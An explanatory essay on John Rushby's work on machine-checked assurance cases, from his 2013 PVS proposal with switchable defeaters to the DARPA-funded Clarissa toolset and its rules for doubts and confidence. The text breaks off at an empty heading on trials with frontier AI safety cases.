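# John Rushby on checking assurance arguments by machine, from 2013 to Clarissa

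## What an assurance case is and why Rushby wants machines to check it

An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has a critical property such as safety or security. When the property is safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. The system's builders write the case, and a regulator or other evaluator decides whether it justifies putting the system into use.

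John Rushby is a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in California. He works on formal verification, which uses computer-checked mathematical proofs to show that a design or program meets its specification. He helped design PVS, SRI's system for writing and checking such proofs. For more than a decade he has argued that such software should check the logic of assurance cases and help people challenge them.

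### The parts of a case

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example from Michael Holloway of NASA. Jon, a teenager too young to drive, wants a lift to a football game from Tim, a college student his family knows, but Jon's father needs convincing.

The top claim is "Tim is a safe driver". Sub-claims, such as that Tim has had no accidents, support it, and evidence, such as testimonials about his driving, supports the sub-claims. An argument step links a claim to the sub-claims or evidence directly beneath it. Steps often need a side-claim, a statement that justifies the link. To get from "Tim holds a licence, has had no accidents and comes well recommended" to "Tim is a safe driver", the father needs a side-claim that gives a reason to think those three things are enough.

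They aren't enough because, as Murugesan and colleagues point out, nobody has mentioned the condition of Tim's car. They also give two other ways the case could go wrong. A testimonial might mention a minor road incident that never reached the official record, which would contradict the sub-claim about accidents. Or Tim's licence might come from a state other than the one where the game takes place.

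Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Jon's father can't establish the truth of everything he hears about Tim, so in practice he has to judge whether what he hears is credible. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, goes further and wants the argument to be indefeasible, meaning so well justified that no credible new information would change the judgement. If a report of bald tyres could still change the father's mind, the case for Tim was not indefeasible.

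Rushby (2015) notes in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* that assurance cases are already standard for trains and nuclear power in Europe and for some medical devices in the United States. Regulators approve airliner software differently. Holloway (2015) recounts in *Explicate '78* that for about two decades the main way to get approval was to comply with the guideline DO-178B, and that its successor, DO-178C, came out in December 2011.

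DO-178C lists 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for Level D, where less is at stake. One objective is to ensure that each low-level requirement is verifiable. The developer shows that the team met every objective, but does not have to explain why meeting them makes the software fit to fly. DO-178C contains no explicit rationale for its own methods either. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, observes that this makes new methods awkward to propose. A developer may use an alternative only with a rationale for why it satisfies the objectives, and nobody has written down the rationale for the original methods.

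DO-178C nevertheless has a good record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airplane incident to faulty software. Investigators had traced some to faulty requirements, but those fall outside the scope of DO-178C. He worries about new methods and new kinds of system, for which that record is not much of a guide.

### The 2013 argument for machine checking

Rushby begins *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (2013) with the size of real assurance cases, which typically run to thousands of pages of documents, diagrams, analyses and tests. An argument has to connect all of this material to the case's claims. Rushby thinks human reviewers are not particularly reliable at evaluating that argument, and cites a 2006 study of industrial safety cases as evidence.

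For that study, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found eight public safety arguments and picked three that a reader without specialist knowledge could follow. Two came from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, and the third concerned a radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. Two of the authors read each case separately, then agreed on which of their notes marked genuine fallacies.

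| Safety case | Pages reviewed | Flagged by reviewer A | Flagged by reviewer B | Distinct fallacies after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation between aircraft | 9 | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Opalinus Clay waste store | 22 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole European airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 14 |

All three cases did contain fallacies, and Rushby is right that the reviewers found different ones, but they disagreed a bit less than it seems. Much of the disagreement in the vertical separation case comes from a single recurring inference, which reviewer B marked every time and reviewer A marked only the first few times. They did disagree about ambiguous language, where each found two instances and none were the same. The numbers shouldn't be given much weight, because they come from two readers and 33 pages, and both airspace cases were preliminary. Still, two careful people couldn't agree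 about nine pages, which makes it hard to be optimistic about agreement on several thousand.

A bigger problem for Rushby is that they found a kind of fallacy a proof checker can't detect. In the vertical separation case, four premises supported the claim that there was enough direct evidence for the validity of the flight crew training design. Only one of them was relevant to validity. The others established that somebody had specified various parts of the training.

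Patrick Graydon, a safety researcher who later joined NASA, pressed this point in *Formal Assurance Arguments*. A formal fallacy is an error in an argument's form, so it remains visible when every term is replaced with a meaningless symbol. Graydon went through the seven kinds of fallacy in the 2006 study and concluded that none is strictly formal. Greenwell and colleagues had left formal fallacies out of their taxonomy because they thought them unlikely to turn up in safety arguments. If an engineer asserts, as a rule, that code meets its deadlines whenever it has passed review and unit tests, the checker will accept the rule and derive the conclusion.

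Rushby could answer that formalization at least makes the engineer write the rule down, so a reviewer can see how bad it is. That seems right, and it may well be the main benefit, but it depends on human reviewers, and nobody had measured it. Graydon surveyed twenty papers that proposed formal assurance arguments and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them. He said Rushby was the only author who candidly treated the benefit as a hypothesis that needed testing.

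Rushby's argument depends on a distinction between logic doubt, which is doubt about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and epistemic doubt, which is doubt about whether the premises are true and complete. Suppose a case uses the rule that a system is safe if it is safe with respect to each of its hazards, and the engineers have dealt with every hazard on their list. A verification system can confirm that safety follows from these premises, but not that the list is complete. Rushby expects justifying that premise to be a major part of the case. He proposes letting machines largely eliminate logic doubt so that people can concentrate on epistemic doubt.

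How much human effort machine checking frees depends on how much reviewers spend on pure logic, which nobody knew. Graydon suggested a simple experiment that would time two groups of volunteers, one looking only for informal fallacies and the other for both formal and informal ones.

Finally, developers, managers and regulators use a case to communicate why the system is supposed to be safe. They are prone to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever supports a view one already holds, and this is a particular danger when the whole document argues for approval. So Rushby wants reviewers to probe a case with "what if" questions. They would drop a premise they distrust, check whether the conclusion still follows, and make the developers respond. In his 2013 proposal they do this with defeaters, which are recorded reasons for doubt that a reviewer can switch on and off in a PVS version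 of the case.

Graydon objects that many readers can't follow a case written in symbolic logic, which makes it a poor means of communication. Software engineers learn symbolic logic at university, but managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors often don't.

### Whether safety arguments can be deductive

All of this assumes that the reasoning in a case should be deductive, meaning that true premises guarantee the conclusion. The rival view is that safety arguments are inherently inductive, so good evidence makes the conclusion highly probable but never certain. Rushby cites Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues for this view. They propose separating the safety argument, which is about the system, from a confidence argument, which gives the reasons for believing the safety argument.

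Rushby gave a fuller reply in 2015. He divides the steps of a case into evidential steps, which go from evidence to a sub-claim, and reasoning steps, which go from sub-claims to a higher claim. People assess the evidential steps by weighing the evidence. Once that weight crosses some threshold of credibility, the sub-claim counts as a settled fact and can be used as a premise in the logic. The reasoning steps must all be deductive.

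The weighing borrows from probability. It isn't enough for evidence E to fit a claim C, because it may fit the opposite of C equally well. So the reviewer compares P(E | C), the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, with P(E | not C), the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. One way to do so, the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, is

(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C)),

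which is close to 1 when the evidence discriminates well and 0 when it doesn't discriminate at all. Rushby works through a toy model of software testing in which a correct system passes its tests with probability 98.53% and an incorrect one with probability 33.07%, for a score of about 0.5. If the testers first insist on high confidence that the specification is testable, the figures become 99.45% and 13.33%, and the score rises to 0.76. He admits that he plucked the inputs from the air. In his view the final decision is a human judgement, and exercises like this one help to inform it.

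One reason not to allow inductive reasoning steps is that nobody can take in a large case whole, so reviewers have to work through it one step at a time. They can judge a deductive step by itself, because the sub-claims either imply the claim or they don't. An inductive step has an admitted gap, and if the gap matters, something elsewhere in the case has to make up for it, so the reviewer can't judge the step by itself.

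Rushby also thinks that nobody can tell how big such a gap is. When sub-claims p1 to pn merely suggest a claim c, there is some missing assumption a that would make them imply it. If the engineers know anything about a, they ought to add it to the case, but if they know nothing about it, they have no basis for estimating how much doubt it leaves.

This dilemma is a little too simple. Engineers might know how often a certain kind of hazard list has turned out to be incomplete, and that record is a fair guide to the size of the gap even if they don't know which hazard is missing. Rushby's natural response would be to make "the list is complete" a sub-claim and offer that record as evidence for or against it.

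Rushby writes that the overall argument is still inductive, with all of the uncertainty located in the assessment of evidence. Graydon had already made this point as a complaint, using the same hazard example. An engineer can make the step deductive by replacing the premise "hazard identification was done adequately" with "all hazards have been identified", but this "would merely relocate the unavoidable induction". Rushby and Graydon agree that the change moves the uncertainty, but disagree about whether moving it is worth the effort.

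Moving the doubt into an explicit claim has some merit. A reviewer can challenge the bold statement "All hazards have been identified", but may miss the same doubt when it is expressed by the word "adequately". Rushby says he prefers deductive steps partly for the pragmatic reason that there is a rigorous procedure for evaluating them and none for inductive ones. He concedes that strictly deductive steps may be very hard to write, but replies that assurance is hard and that an inductive shortcut only appears to make it easier.

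The threshold has its own drawback when a case has many premises. Suppose there are twenty independent premises and the evidence justifies 99% confidence in each. Each premise might cross the threshold, and the logic then treats them all as true. But the probability that all twenty are true is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%, so even a valid argument can leave nearly a one in five chance that at least one premise is false.

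### From the argument to Clarissa

Rushby's main collaborator after this was Robin Bloomfield of Adelard, the London firm behind ASCE, a commercial editor for assurance cases. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a method for building and assessing cases. Reasoning steps should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", and engineers must acknowledge any gap that remains. This is slightly milder than Rushby's position in 2015. The finished case must be indefeasible. Some doubts will always remain, but people must know about them, examine them and consciously decide how to treat them. Bloomfield and Rushby also assess confidence separately from soundness. They multiply the confidence figures for independent sub-claims, so they would report the 82% for the case with twenty premises.

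DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the tools through a program called Automated Rapid Certification Of Software, or ARCOS. The program aims to automate the evaluation of evidence about software so that certifiers can quickly determine whether a system's risk is acceptable. On its *ARCOS* page, DARPA says that the volume of evidence can overwhelm human experts, that evaluators bring their own biases and must interpret vague requirements, and that there is no principled way to evaluate a component once and reuse the result in every system that contains it. These concerns overlap with what Rushby wanted in 2013, but DARPA lists the use of human evaluators among the obstacles to scale, while Rushby wanted machines to take over checking the logic so that human review could go deeper.

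Clarissa (Consistent Logical Automated Reasoning for Integrated System Software Assurance) is the toolset that Honeywell, Adelard, SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas built under ARCOS. It extends ASCE and uses s(CASP), a logic-programming engine, to query a case and explain the answers. Bloomfield (2024) names Srivatsan Varadarajan of Honeywell, Gopal Gupta of the University of Texas at Dallas, Rushby and himself as researchers on the project. SRI took part under a subcontract to Honeywell (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, 2024).

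In *CLARISSA*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues criticize certification by prescribed process more strongly than Rushby did in 2015. They acknowledge its proven track record but argue that it slows the adoption of innovations that could make certification cheaper, because developers can't see the reasons behind the rules and regulators know far less about the design than developers do.

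## The 2013 proposal to write the argument as a formal proof

Rushby's early proposals are much simpler than Clarissa. He wanted engineers to write the argument of an assurance case in the language of an existing verification system, such as PVS, and let the system check the proof.

This takes more than ordinary formal verification, because engineers also have to justify the premises and explain why the concluding formula means the same as the claim in plain English. Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, illustrates the difference with his PVS proof of the ontological argument for the existence of God. The proof is formally correct, but most readers will want to examine the premises more closely.

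A safety case also has to cover more than software verification, which usually shows that the source code implements the high-level requirements. The case must also cover whether those requirements are right, and whether the compiler, operating system and hardware make the program behave as its source code suggests. Much of this is ill-suited to proof, so Rushby would use logic to keep track of what follows from what, and justify the rest with a rule equivalent to "because an expert says so", attaching the expert's reasons as a comment.

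A rule like that can hide a lot, so he wants engineers to break big expert judgements into smaller ones joined by explicit reasoning. He also wants premises to be no stronger than the case needs. For example, a simulation model of a car's brakes contains equations for the exact deceleration in given circumstances, but the safety argument may need only the maximum stopping distance, which should be easier for experts to check.

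### Recording a reviewer's assent

Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, had already worked out how to put the expert's word into the logic. Suppose a hazard analysis concludes that a system has exactly three hazards. Instead of asserting this outright, the engineer writes

good_doc(hazard_doc) implies allhazards(claim, system, context) = {H1, H2, H3}.

Here hazard_doc stands for the report of the hazard analysis, and good_doc is a predicate with no built-in meaning. PVS can't prove good_doc(hazard_doc), so at first the proof can't use the list of hazards. Once the reviewers have read the report and are satisfied with it, they add good_doc(hazard_doc) as an axiom, and the proof can then use the list.

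Rushby admits that the deduction is trivial, but it is useful because PVS can report which axioms the proof used, which here gives a list of the documents that somebody had to approve. Separate versions of the predicate can distinguish the developers' approval from the regulator's. He expected proofs of this kind to be large but simple, and PVS checked his short example in seconds.

### Switching doubts on and off

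The 2013 defeaters let reviewers disagree with a premise, whereas the 2010 device records agreement. Rushby gives each premise p a switch d, and replaces p with "if not d, then p". Every switch is initially off, so the proof goes through as before. A reviewer who doubts p turns d on. The statement "if not d, then p" is still true, but it no longer yields p, and the reviewer reruns the proof to see whether the conclusion still follows. If the proof fails, the argument needed p, but the system may still be safe.

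This is logically the same as the 2010 device, with "not d" in place of good_doc, except that a premise with a defeater counts until somebody objects, whereas a premise with good_doc does not count until somebody approves it. The 2010 default seems more prudent for a safety case, though engineers could use both devices on the same premise.

Rushby uses a standard example from artificial intelligence, with the premises that Tweety is a bird and that birds can fly. A reviewer can turn on the doubt about flying and see that "Tweety can fly" no longer follows. The switches also work in reverse. The reviewer can assert that Tweety is a bird that can't fly and ask for an explanation. The solver then searches for switches that would make everything consistent, and finds the doubt about whether birds can fly.

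Engineers already diagnose broken equipment this way, by giving each component an "abnormal" switch and searching for the settings that explain the fault. Yices, SRI's constraint solver, can help by finding a set of statements that can't all be true together, or the settings that preserve as many statements as possible, with more weight on the important ones. For a safety case, the reviewer would assert that the system is unsafe, and the solver would return the doubts that could be responsible.

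### Three hazards and then a fourth

Rushby tries this out on a short safety case that Holloway had written in prose. The case is for a control system with three hazards:

- Formal verification shows that the developers have eliminated H1.
- H2 is catastrophic, so its probability must be below one in a million a year. A fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, says that it is.
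- H3 is major, with a limit of one in a thousand a year, and another fault tree analysis says that the system meets it.

According to a final paragraph, the developers built the primary protection system to integrity level 4 and the secondary one to level 2. A higher level means a more rigorous process.

That paragraph doesn't connect to the rest, because nothing in the argument about H2 or H3 uses the integrity levels. The gap is easy to miss in prose, but writing the argument in PVS exposes it, because somebody has to write the rule that uses the levels. Rushby guesses that the fault tree for H2 assumes the primary system's software rarely fails, and that the level 4 process is the reason to believe it. So he writes a rule that the system handles a hazard if the hazard is catastrophic and the process reached level 4, or if it is major and the process reached level 2. He adds that a system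 is safe if it handles all its hazards, and that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards. PVS then proves that the system is safe.

The repair also has a gap, because the new rule mentions severities and integrity levels but not the fault tree probabilities, which Rushby included in his 2010 version of the same example. PVS proves the system safe whether or not the rule mentions these probabilities.

Next, the reviewers ask about H2 and H3 occurring together, since a standard worry with two protection systems is that both will fail on the same occasion. The developers add this joint hazard as H23, classify it as catastrophic, and add a rule that the system handles H23 if it handles H2 and H3. The exchange then goes like this:

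| Move | Doubt about the H23 rule | Doubt about earlier use | Does PVS prove safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers add H23 and the rule for it | Off | Not yet in the case | Yes |
| Reviewers object that separate evidence for H2 and H3 isn't evidence about both at once | On | Not yet in the case | No |
| Developers cite earlier use of the combined protection systems in a similar setting | On | Off | Yes |
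| Reviewers doubt that the setting was similar enough | On | On | No |
| Reviewers accept that the two doubts aren't both true | Left open | Left open | Yes |

PVS can complete the proof without anyone settling which doubt is true. If the doubt about the H23 rule is false, the evidence for H2 and H3 covers the joint hazard, and if the doubt about earlier use is false, the experience with the other system covers it. The new premise, "not both", guarantees that at least one doubt is false, so the system handles H23 in every remaining case. A search in reverse would give the same answer, because the system can be unsafe only if both doubts are true, which the premise rules out.

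Engineers call this a multi-legged argument. A second proof of the same theorem adds little in ordinary verification, but it can help in an assurance case because either proof might rest on a false premise.

But the conclusion now depends on "not both", which PVS can't check. The reviewers accept it because the legs seem independent, though even independence doesn't strictly guarantee it. Suppose each doubt has a 10% chance of being true. If they are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are true, and assuming "not both" means treating that chance as zero. If they share a cause, the chance could be as high as 10%. For example, extreme cold might disable both protection systems at once, and the earlier system might only have run somewhere warm. Then the separate evidence for H2 and H3 isn't enough, the earlier setting wasn't similar, and both legs fail for the same reason.

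A reviewer could put a switch on "not both" as well, but would then need a reason to leave that switch off. Rushby suggests future research on attaching probabilities to the doubts.

H23 can't be more probable than H2, because H2 is one of the two events that make it up. So if the probability of H2 is below one in a million a year, H23 also meets the developers' limit of one in a million. The reviewers' objection makes sense only if they distrust the figure for H2, perhaps because the fault tree assumed that the secondary system would be working. That may well be their concern, but the PVS version can't show it, because it leaves out the probabilities. Rushby mentions the alternative of writing the top levels of the fault trees into the logic. That would have been the better choice here, because it would have made the question of independence explicit.

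### Why contradictions are dangerous

If the reviewers then learn that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins can't fly, the premises conflict. Researchers have developed special logics for this situation. In some of them, the more specific rule takes precedence, so it follows that Tweety can't fly.

Rushby doesn't want such logics used to evaluate assurance cases. If the premises of a safety case conflict, he wants people to notice the conflict, agree on the facts, rewrite the premises and then use ordinary logic. In his 2015 report, he grants that special logics suit a robot whose sensors disagree, or an emergency doctor who has to act on incomplete test results. But the people behind a safety case have a responsibility to resolve the conflict rather than calculate a reasonable conclusion in spite of it. He does allow special logics as a way to investigate a case. His position seems right,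 because an inference rule is not a good enough reason to fly a plane when experts can't agree on whether a premise is true.

In ordinary logic, though, contradictory premises prove anything. For example, "Tweety can fly" implies that either Tweety can fly or the reactor is safe. If "Tweety can't fly" is also a premise, it follows that the reactor is safe. A successful proof is therefore worthless unless the premises are consistent.

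The switches make it easy to create a contradiction by accident. Suppose that after everyone has agreed on "not both", a new reviewer turns on both doubts and forgets to delete that premise. The premises now contradict each other, so PVS can prove that the system is safe even though this reviewer has both doubts.

In Rushby's own example, inspection was enough to show that the premises stayed consistent. He says larger cases need an automated check for whatever switch settings the reviewers choose. One method, which he describes in 2015, is to construct an interpretation that makes all the premises true at once, which is impossible if they conflict.

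### Whether formalization helps anyone

Consistency isn't enough either. In Graydon's example, a logic program concludes that the Desert Bank is adjacent to a river because the Desert Bank is a bank and banks are adjacent to rivers. The inference is valid and each premise is true in some sense of "bank", but the premises use the word in different senses.

Graydon's more damaging objection is to having machines check the logic while people check the premises. Suppose a premise gives a task's execution time, measured on the false assumption that nothing ever interrupts the task. Whether this matters depends on how the number is used in the argument. So reviewers can't judge the premise without reading the logic, even though the machine was supposed to do that for them.

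Rushby's answer is to remove the premise and see what fails. Graydon replies that Rushby doesn't explain what to do when an error is a matter of degree. If the task runs 5% longer than the time given in the premise, deleting the premise isn't very informative. A reviewer could put in the larger number and rerun the proof, since PVS can do arithmetic, but the 2013 example includes no such test.

Only one of the twenty papers in Graydon's survey tried to justify formalization by showing that real cases contain the errors a proof checker could catch. That paper cited the study by Greenwell and colleagues, which had found errors of other kinds. Another group reported that some of its industrial partners saw no use for the formal part of a security argument and wanted to go straight to the informal part.

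None of this would have surprised Rushby, who in 2010 had called for experiments. He didn't know whether faulty logic was a threat in real cases, but he suspected it might be, because theorem provers had repeatedly found flaws in his own arguments that he had been sure were sound.

In 2015 Rushby largely conceded the point about the Greenwell study, but replied that the discipline of writing a case deductively makes such fallacies less likely and easier to detect. The unconnected paragraph in Holloway's example supports this reply, because Rushby found the gap while trying to write the rules, before PVS had proved anything. But it is one paragraph in a teaching example, and a careful reader might have caught the gap without PVS.

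Rushby is open about how little the 2013 example can establish. He thinks the main attraction of the method is that it can use the full power of modern verification tools and "should therefore scale to large examples", but he didn't test this expectation. In the slides for his talk, he adds that all the manipulations in the example are propositional, meaning they only combine whole statements with words like "and", "or" and "not". The example therefore hardly uses the power he is counting on for large cases. He also doesn't estimate the work needed to turn thousands of pages into logic. The research plan in his companion paper was to "try this out and see if it works".

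## How Clarissa checks structure, doubts and confidence

Clarissa's basic check uses much simpler logic than PVS. The claims are English sentences in the boxes of a diagram rather than formulas about hazards and severities, and the check treats each sentence as a single unit.

### Five kinds of argument step

Engineers can connect the boxes in only five ways, which Varadarajan and colleagues call building blocks:

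- **Concretion** replaces a vague claim with a more precise one. "The software is correct" might become "the software satisfies DO-178C".
- **Substitution** supports a claim about one thing or property with a claim about another. For example, engineers infer that a program has no unreachable code because their tests achieved MC/DC coverage, a demanding measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program's decisions.
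- **Decomposition** splits a claim into claims about parts, such as subsystems, hazards or periods of time.
- **Calculation** works out one quantity from others, such as a database's average response time from how often the data is already in the cache and how long it takes to fetch otherwise.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to a test report, an analysis or some other piece of evidence.

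Using evidence normally takes two steps. Evidence incorporation establishes something measured, and a substitution then derives something useful from it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, illustrate the difference with damaged American planes in the Second World War. The planes that came back had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armour for the fuselage. The measurements were sound, but the step from damage to survival was mistaken because planes with heavy engine damage hadn't come back. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended armour where there were no holes.

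### What a valid graph guarantees

Every step above the evidence has the logical form "if the side-claim and all of the sub-claims are true, so is the claim above them." An argument made of such steps is valid as long as each sub-claim is exactly the claim that some other step establishes. In Clarissa the two are the same box, so they can't differ. ASCE therefore only has to look for gaps, such as claims without arguments, missing evidence and missing side-claims, which it can do without interpreting the claims. It would probably have caught the unconnected paragraph about integrity levels that Rushby found in Holloway's example.

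A valid graph guarantees very little, because the validity check doesn't interpret the sentences. An engineer can put "the code passed review" under "the code meets its deadlines", and the graph is still valid. Each step comes with a written justification, and people have to judge whether it shows that the claim follows. Bloomfield and Rushby leave soundness to human judgement, so Varadarajan and colleagues go too far when they include the soundness of reasoning steps in their list of ASCE's structural checks.

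PVS could do some of the reasoning within a step, such as arithmetic or checking that the argument covers every hazard on a list. Clarissa's basic check leaves that to the reader. The loss may be small in practice, because Rushby's 2013 example hardly used this ability. Managers who can't read symbolic logic can at least read the claims in Clarissa.

I find the default setting more worrying.

Clarissa treats every justification as good until somebody attaches a defeater, and for evidence it checks only that the evidence is present. It has no box for reviewers to tick once they have read a justification. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer defeaters to ticks because a defeater records the reason for an objection, which a missing tick doesn't. But without ticks, a case nobody has read can look the same as one that everybody has read and approved. Rushby's 2010 device avoided this problem because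 a document counted for nothing until reviewers approved it.

### True, false and unsupported

The 2024 rules give every claim one of three values. At the bottom of the graph, a claim about something measured is true if the evidence is there, and an assumption is true if the engineers have justified it. A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported. Further up, a claim is true if its side-claim and all of its sub-claims are true, and otherwise it is unsupported.

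Even a false sub-claim only makes the claim above it unsupported. If Tim turns out to have had an accident, the argument that he is a safe driver fails, but concluding that he is an unsafe one would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. A claim in the graph can become false only through evidence that contradicts the claim it was meant to support, as when tests reveal failures, or through a special kind of defeater.

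An ordinary defeater, which Bloomfield and colleagues call exploratory, only has to cast doubt on its target. It can point to a claim, a justification, a piece of evidence or another defeater. An exact defeater directly negates a claim or another defeater. Clarissa can't detect whether one English sentence negates another, so the user has to specify when one does.

| Value of the defeater | Effect of an exploratory defeater on the claim | Effect of an exact defeater on the claim |
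|---|---|---|
| True | Unsupported | False |
| False | None | True |
| Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

A new doubt starts out unsupported because it has no argument beneath it. Even so, it makes the claim it affects unsupported, along with everything that depends on that claim. If an investigation confirms the doubt, the developers have to repair the case and perhaps the system. If the investigation refutes it, often with a second defeater aimed at the first one's argument, the original claim is supported again, and the doubt and its refutation can stay in the diagram as a comment.

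People can also accept a doubt as a residual risk, with a written reason. The rules then treat the defeater as false, although nobody has shown that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby grade such risks as significant, minor or negligible, and don't allow anyone to accept a significant one. Minor risks can add up, so ten of a kind might be acceptable but not a hundred. Clarissa counts them, and experts set the thresholds.

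### A light that works now

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with a light that an electrician has just installed. The top claim, "Light is OK", rests on sub-claims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and on a side-claim that nothing else needs considering. All of these are true, so the top claim is true.

A reviewer then attaches an exploratory defeater to the side-claim, because a part might work now but fail soon. Any one of three sub-claims would sustain this doubt, namely that the bulb will soon wear out, that the switch will, or that the wiring will soon fail. They therefore sit beneath a disjunctive step, which makes the claim above it true if at least one sub-claim is true.

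The developers answer the worry about the bulb with an exact defeater, "Bulb has long life", and evidence that the bulb is an LED. This makes "the bulb soon wears out" false. But nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, and either could fail. The doubt therefore remains unsupported, and so do the side-claim and "Light is OK". The developers should say how long the light must last and add future failures to the main argument.

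Even if they also refuted the failures of the switch and the wiring, the doubt would still be unsupported, because under the written rules a disjunctive step never makes a claim false. This is cautious, since the light might fail in some fourth way. But it causes trouble for eliminative argumentation, in which engineers try to establish "the light is OK" by refuting every reason why it might not be. Even with a side-claim that the list of reasons is complete, "the light is not OK" would be unsupported rather than false, so the engineers could not establish their conclusion. They would need another exact defeater with a positive argument beneath it, which largely removes the benefit of arguing by elimination.

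It's also unclear how much of this the software can do. Varadarajan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had extended the tools to handle refutation at several levels. But the 2024 report on defeaters says the implementation "does not currently support refutational reasoning". The later statement is more specific, so the light example is best read as a design.

### Whether the rules are a special logic

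Rushby didn't want special logics to evaluate assurance cases, and these rules look a lot like one. They have three values, and they are non-monotonic, meaning that new information can take a conclusion away, as happened to "Light is OK" when somebody raised a doubt.

Bloomfield and colleagues reply that the rules only locate the contested parts of a case and don't determine what to believe when premises conflict. If a reviewer objected that Tweety is a penguin, "Tweety can fly" would become unsupported rather than false, and people would have to revise the premises, as Rushby wanted in 2013. So the tension is mostly superficial. Once reviewers have refuted every exploratory defeater, deleting those defeaters would not change the verdict. Residual risks are the exception, because the verdict then depends on a decision to set a doubt aside.

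The new rules also avoid one danger of the 2013 switches, which could accidentally create a contradiction and so let PVS prove anything. An exploratory defeater against the main argument can only remove support from it.

Clarissa's rules don't allow reasoning by cases. With the joint hazard H23, PVS could prove safety without settling which of two doubts was true, as long as they weren't both true. In Clarissa, two open doubts leave both affected claims unsupported. The developers would have to write "at least one of these arguments holds" as a separate claim and persuade people to accept it.

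### Weighing the evidence

To judge whether evidence is strong enough, Clarissa mainly uses two confirmation measures. For a claim C and evidence E, they are

Keynes = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

Good = log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)],

where ¬C means that C is false. The Keynes measure shows how much the evidence raises the probability of the claim. The Good measure uses the same two probabilities as the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure. Both are zero when the evidence is irrelevant.

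A claim can be very probable even though its evidence is worthless. Suppose engineers are already 95% sure that a program has no unreachable code, and then a reviewer who approves 80% of programs regardless of quality approves this one. The claim is still 95% probable, but the Keynes and Good measures are both zero. Now suppose a different claim starts at 50%, and a test produces a result that has a 90% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The result raises the claim's probability to only 90%, but the Keynes measure is 0.26 and the Good measure is 0.95, in base-10 logarithms.

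The measures can also disagree. If the same test result supports a claim that started at 95% probability, the Good measure is still 0.95, but the Keynes measure falls to 0.02 because the probability could rise only a little. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the measures to agree about strong evidence, but a fixed threshold for the Keynes measure would penalize claims that people already had good reason to believe.

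A high score isn't enough either. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of drawing a card and learning that it is an ace. This raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4, for a Keynes score of 1.11. If that crossed the threshold, "ace of hearts" would count as a fact, and it would follow that the card is red, though the evidence has no bearing on its colour. They would require separate support for "ace" and "hearts". Requiring the claim to be probable would also help.

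By the same mathematics, varied evidence can support a claim more than repeated tests of one kind. If a thousand successful tests make it 99.9% likely that the next one will succeed, that success can multiply the probability of the claim by at most 1/0.999. The result of a different method, such as analysing the code without running it, is harder to predict, so a favourable result can raise the probability more.

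### Adding up the doubts

Once people have judged a case sound, Clarissa can estimate how much confidence they should have in its top claim. The doubt in a claim is one minus the confidence in it. Under the sum-of-doubts rule, the doubt in a claim is at most the sum of the doubts in its sub-claims and side-claim. If two sub-claims have doubts of 0.01 and 0.02 and the side-claim has a doubt of 0.01, the doubt in the claim above them is at most 0.04, so the confidence in it is at least 0.96.

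The rule works because the claim can be false only if at least one of those three statements is false, and the probability of that can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being false, however the statements are related. Multiplying the confidences instead gives 96.05%, but assumes the statements are independent.

In a large case, small doubts add up quickly. Bloomfield and Rushby consider steps with three sub-claims and a side-claim, starting from a doubt of 0.01 in each item at the bottom. The doubt is 0.04 after one level, 0.16 after two, 0.64 after three, and the maximum of 1 after four. Multiplying the confidences instead gives 7% confidence after four levels. Four levels require 256 items at the bottom, so to guarantee 95% confidence at the top, each item would need about 99.98% confidence.

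Bloomfield and Rushby use the numbers to compare parts of a case and find weak spots, which Clarissa can colour red or amber. They don't take the absolute values very seriously. Users can also adjust the figures by hand, for example if they think several small, well-justified steps deserve more confidence than one large step. This is reasonable, but it also lets developers change results they don't like.

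They expect a reasonable estimate to lie between the results of the two methods, but it needn't. If the sub-claims tend to be true together, perhaps because the same competent team did all the work, the right figure can be higher than the result of multiplication.

Graydon and Holloway had earlier examined twelve other ways of quantifying confidence in assurance cases and found that all could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that those methods fail because they try to assess soundness and confidence at once. Assessing the two separately was a promising idea, but they hadn't yet tried their method on Graydon and Holloway's examples, which they planned to do after finishing the tools.

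The absolute number does matter in one statistical argument that Bloomfield and Rushby describe. It combines confidence that a system has no dangerous faults with a record of failure-free operation to predict the system's future safety, and is useful only if the initial confidence is above 90%. They concede that their propagation methods may have difficulty reaching this level, and expect people to make the final judgment by weighing the case as a whole.

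### Trials on frontier AI safety cases

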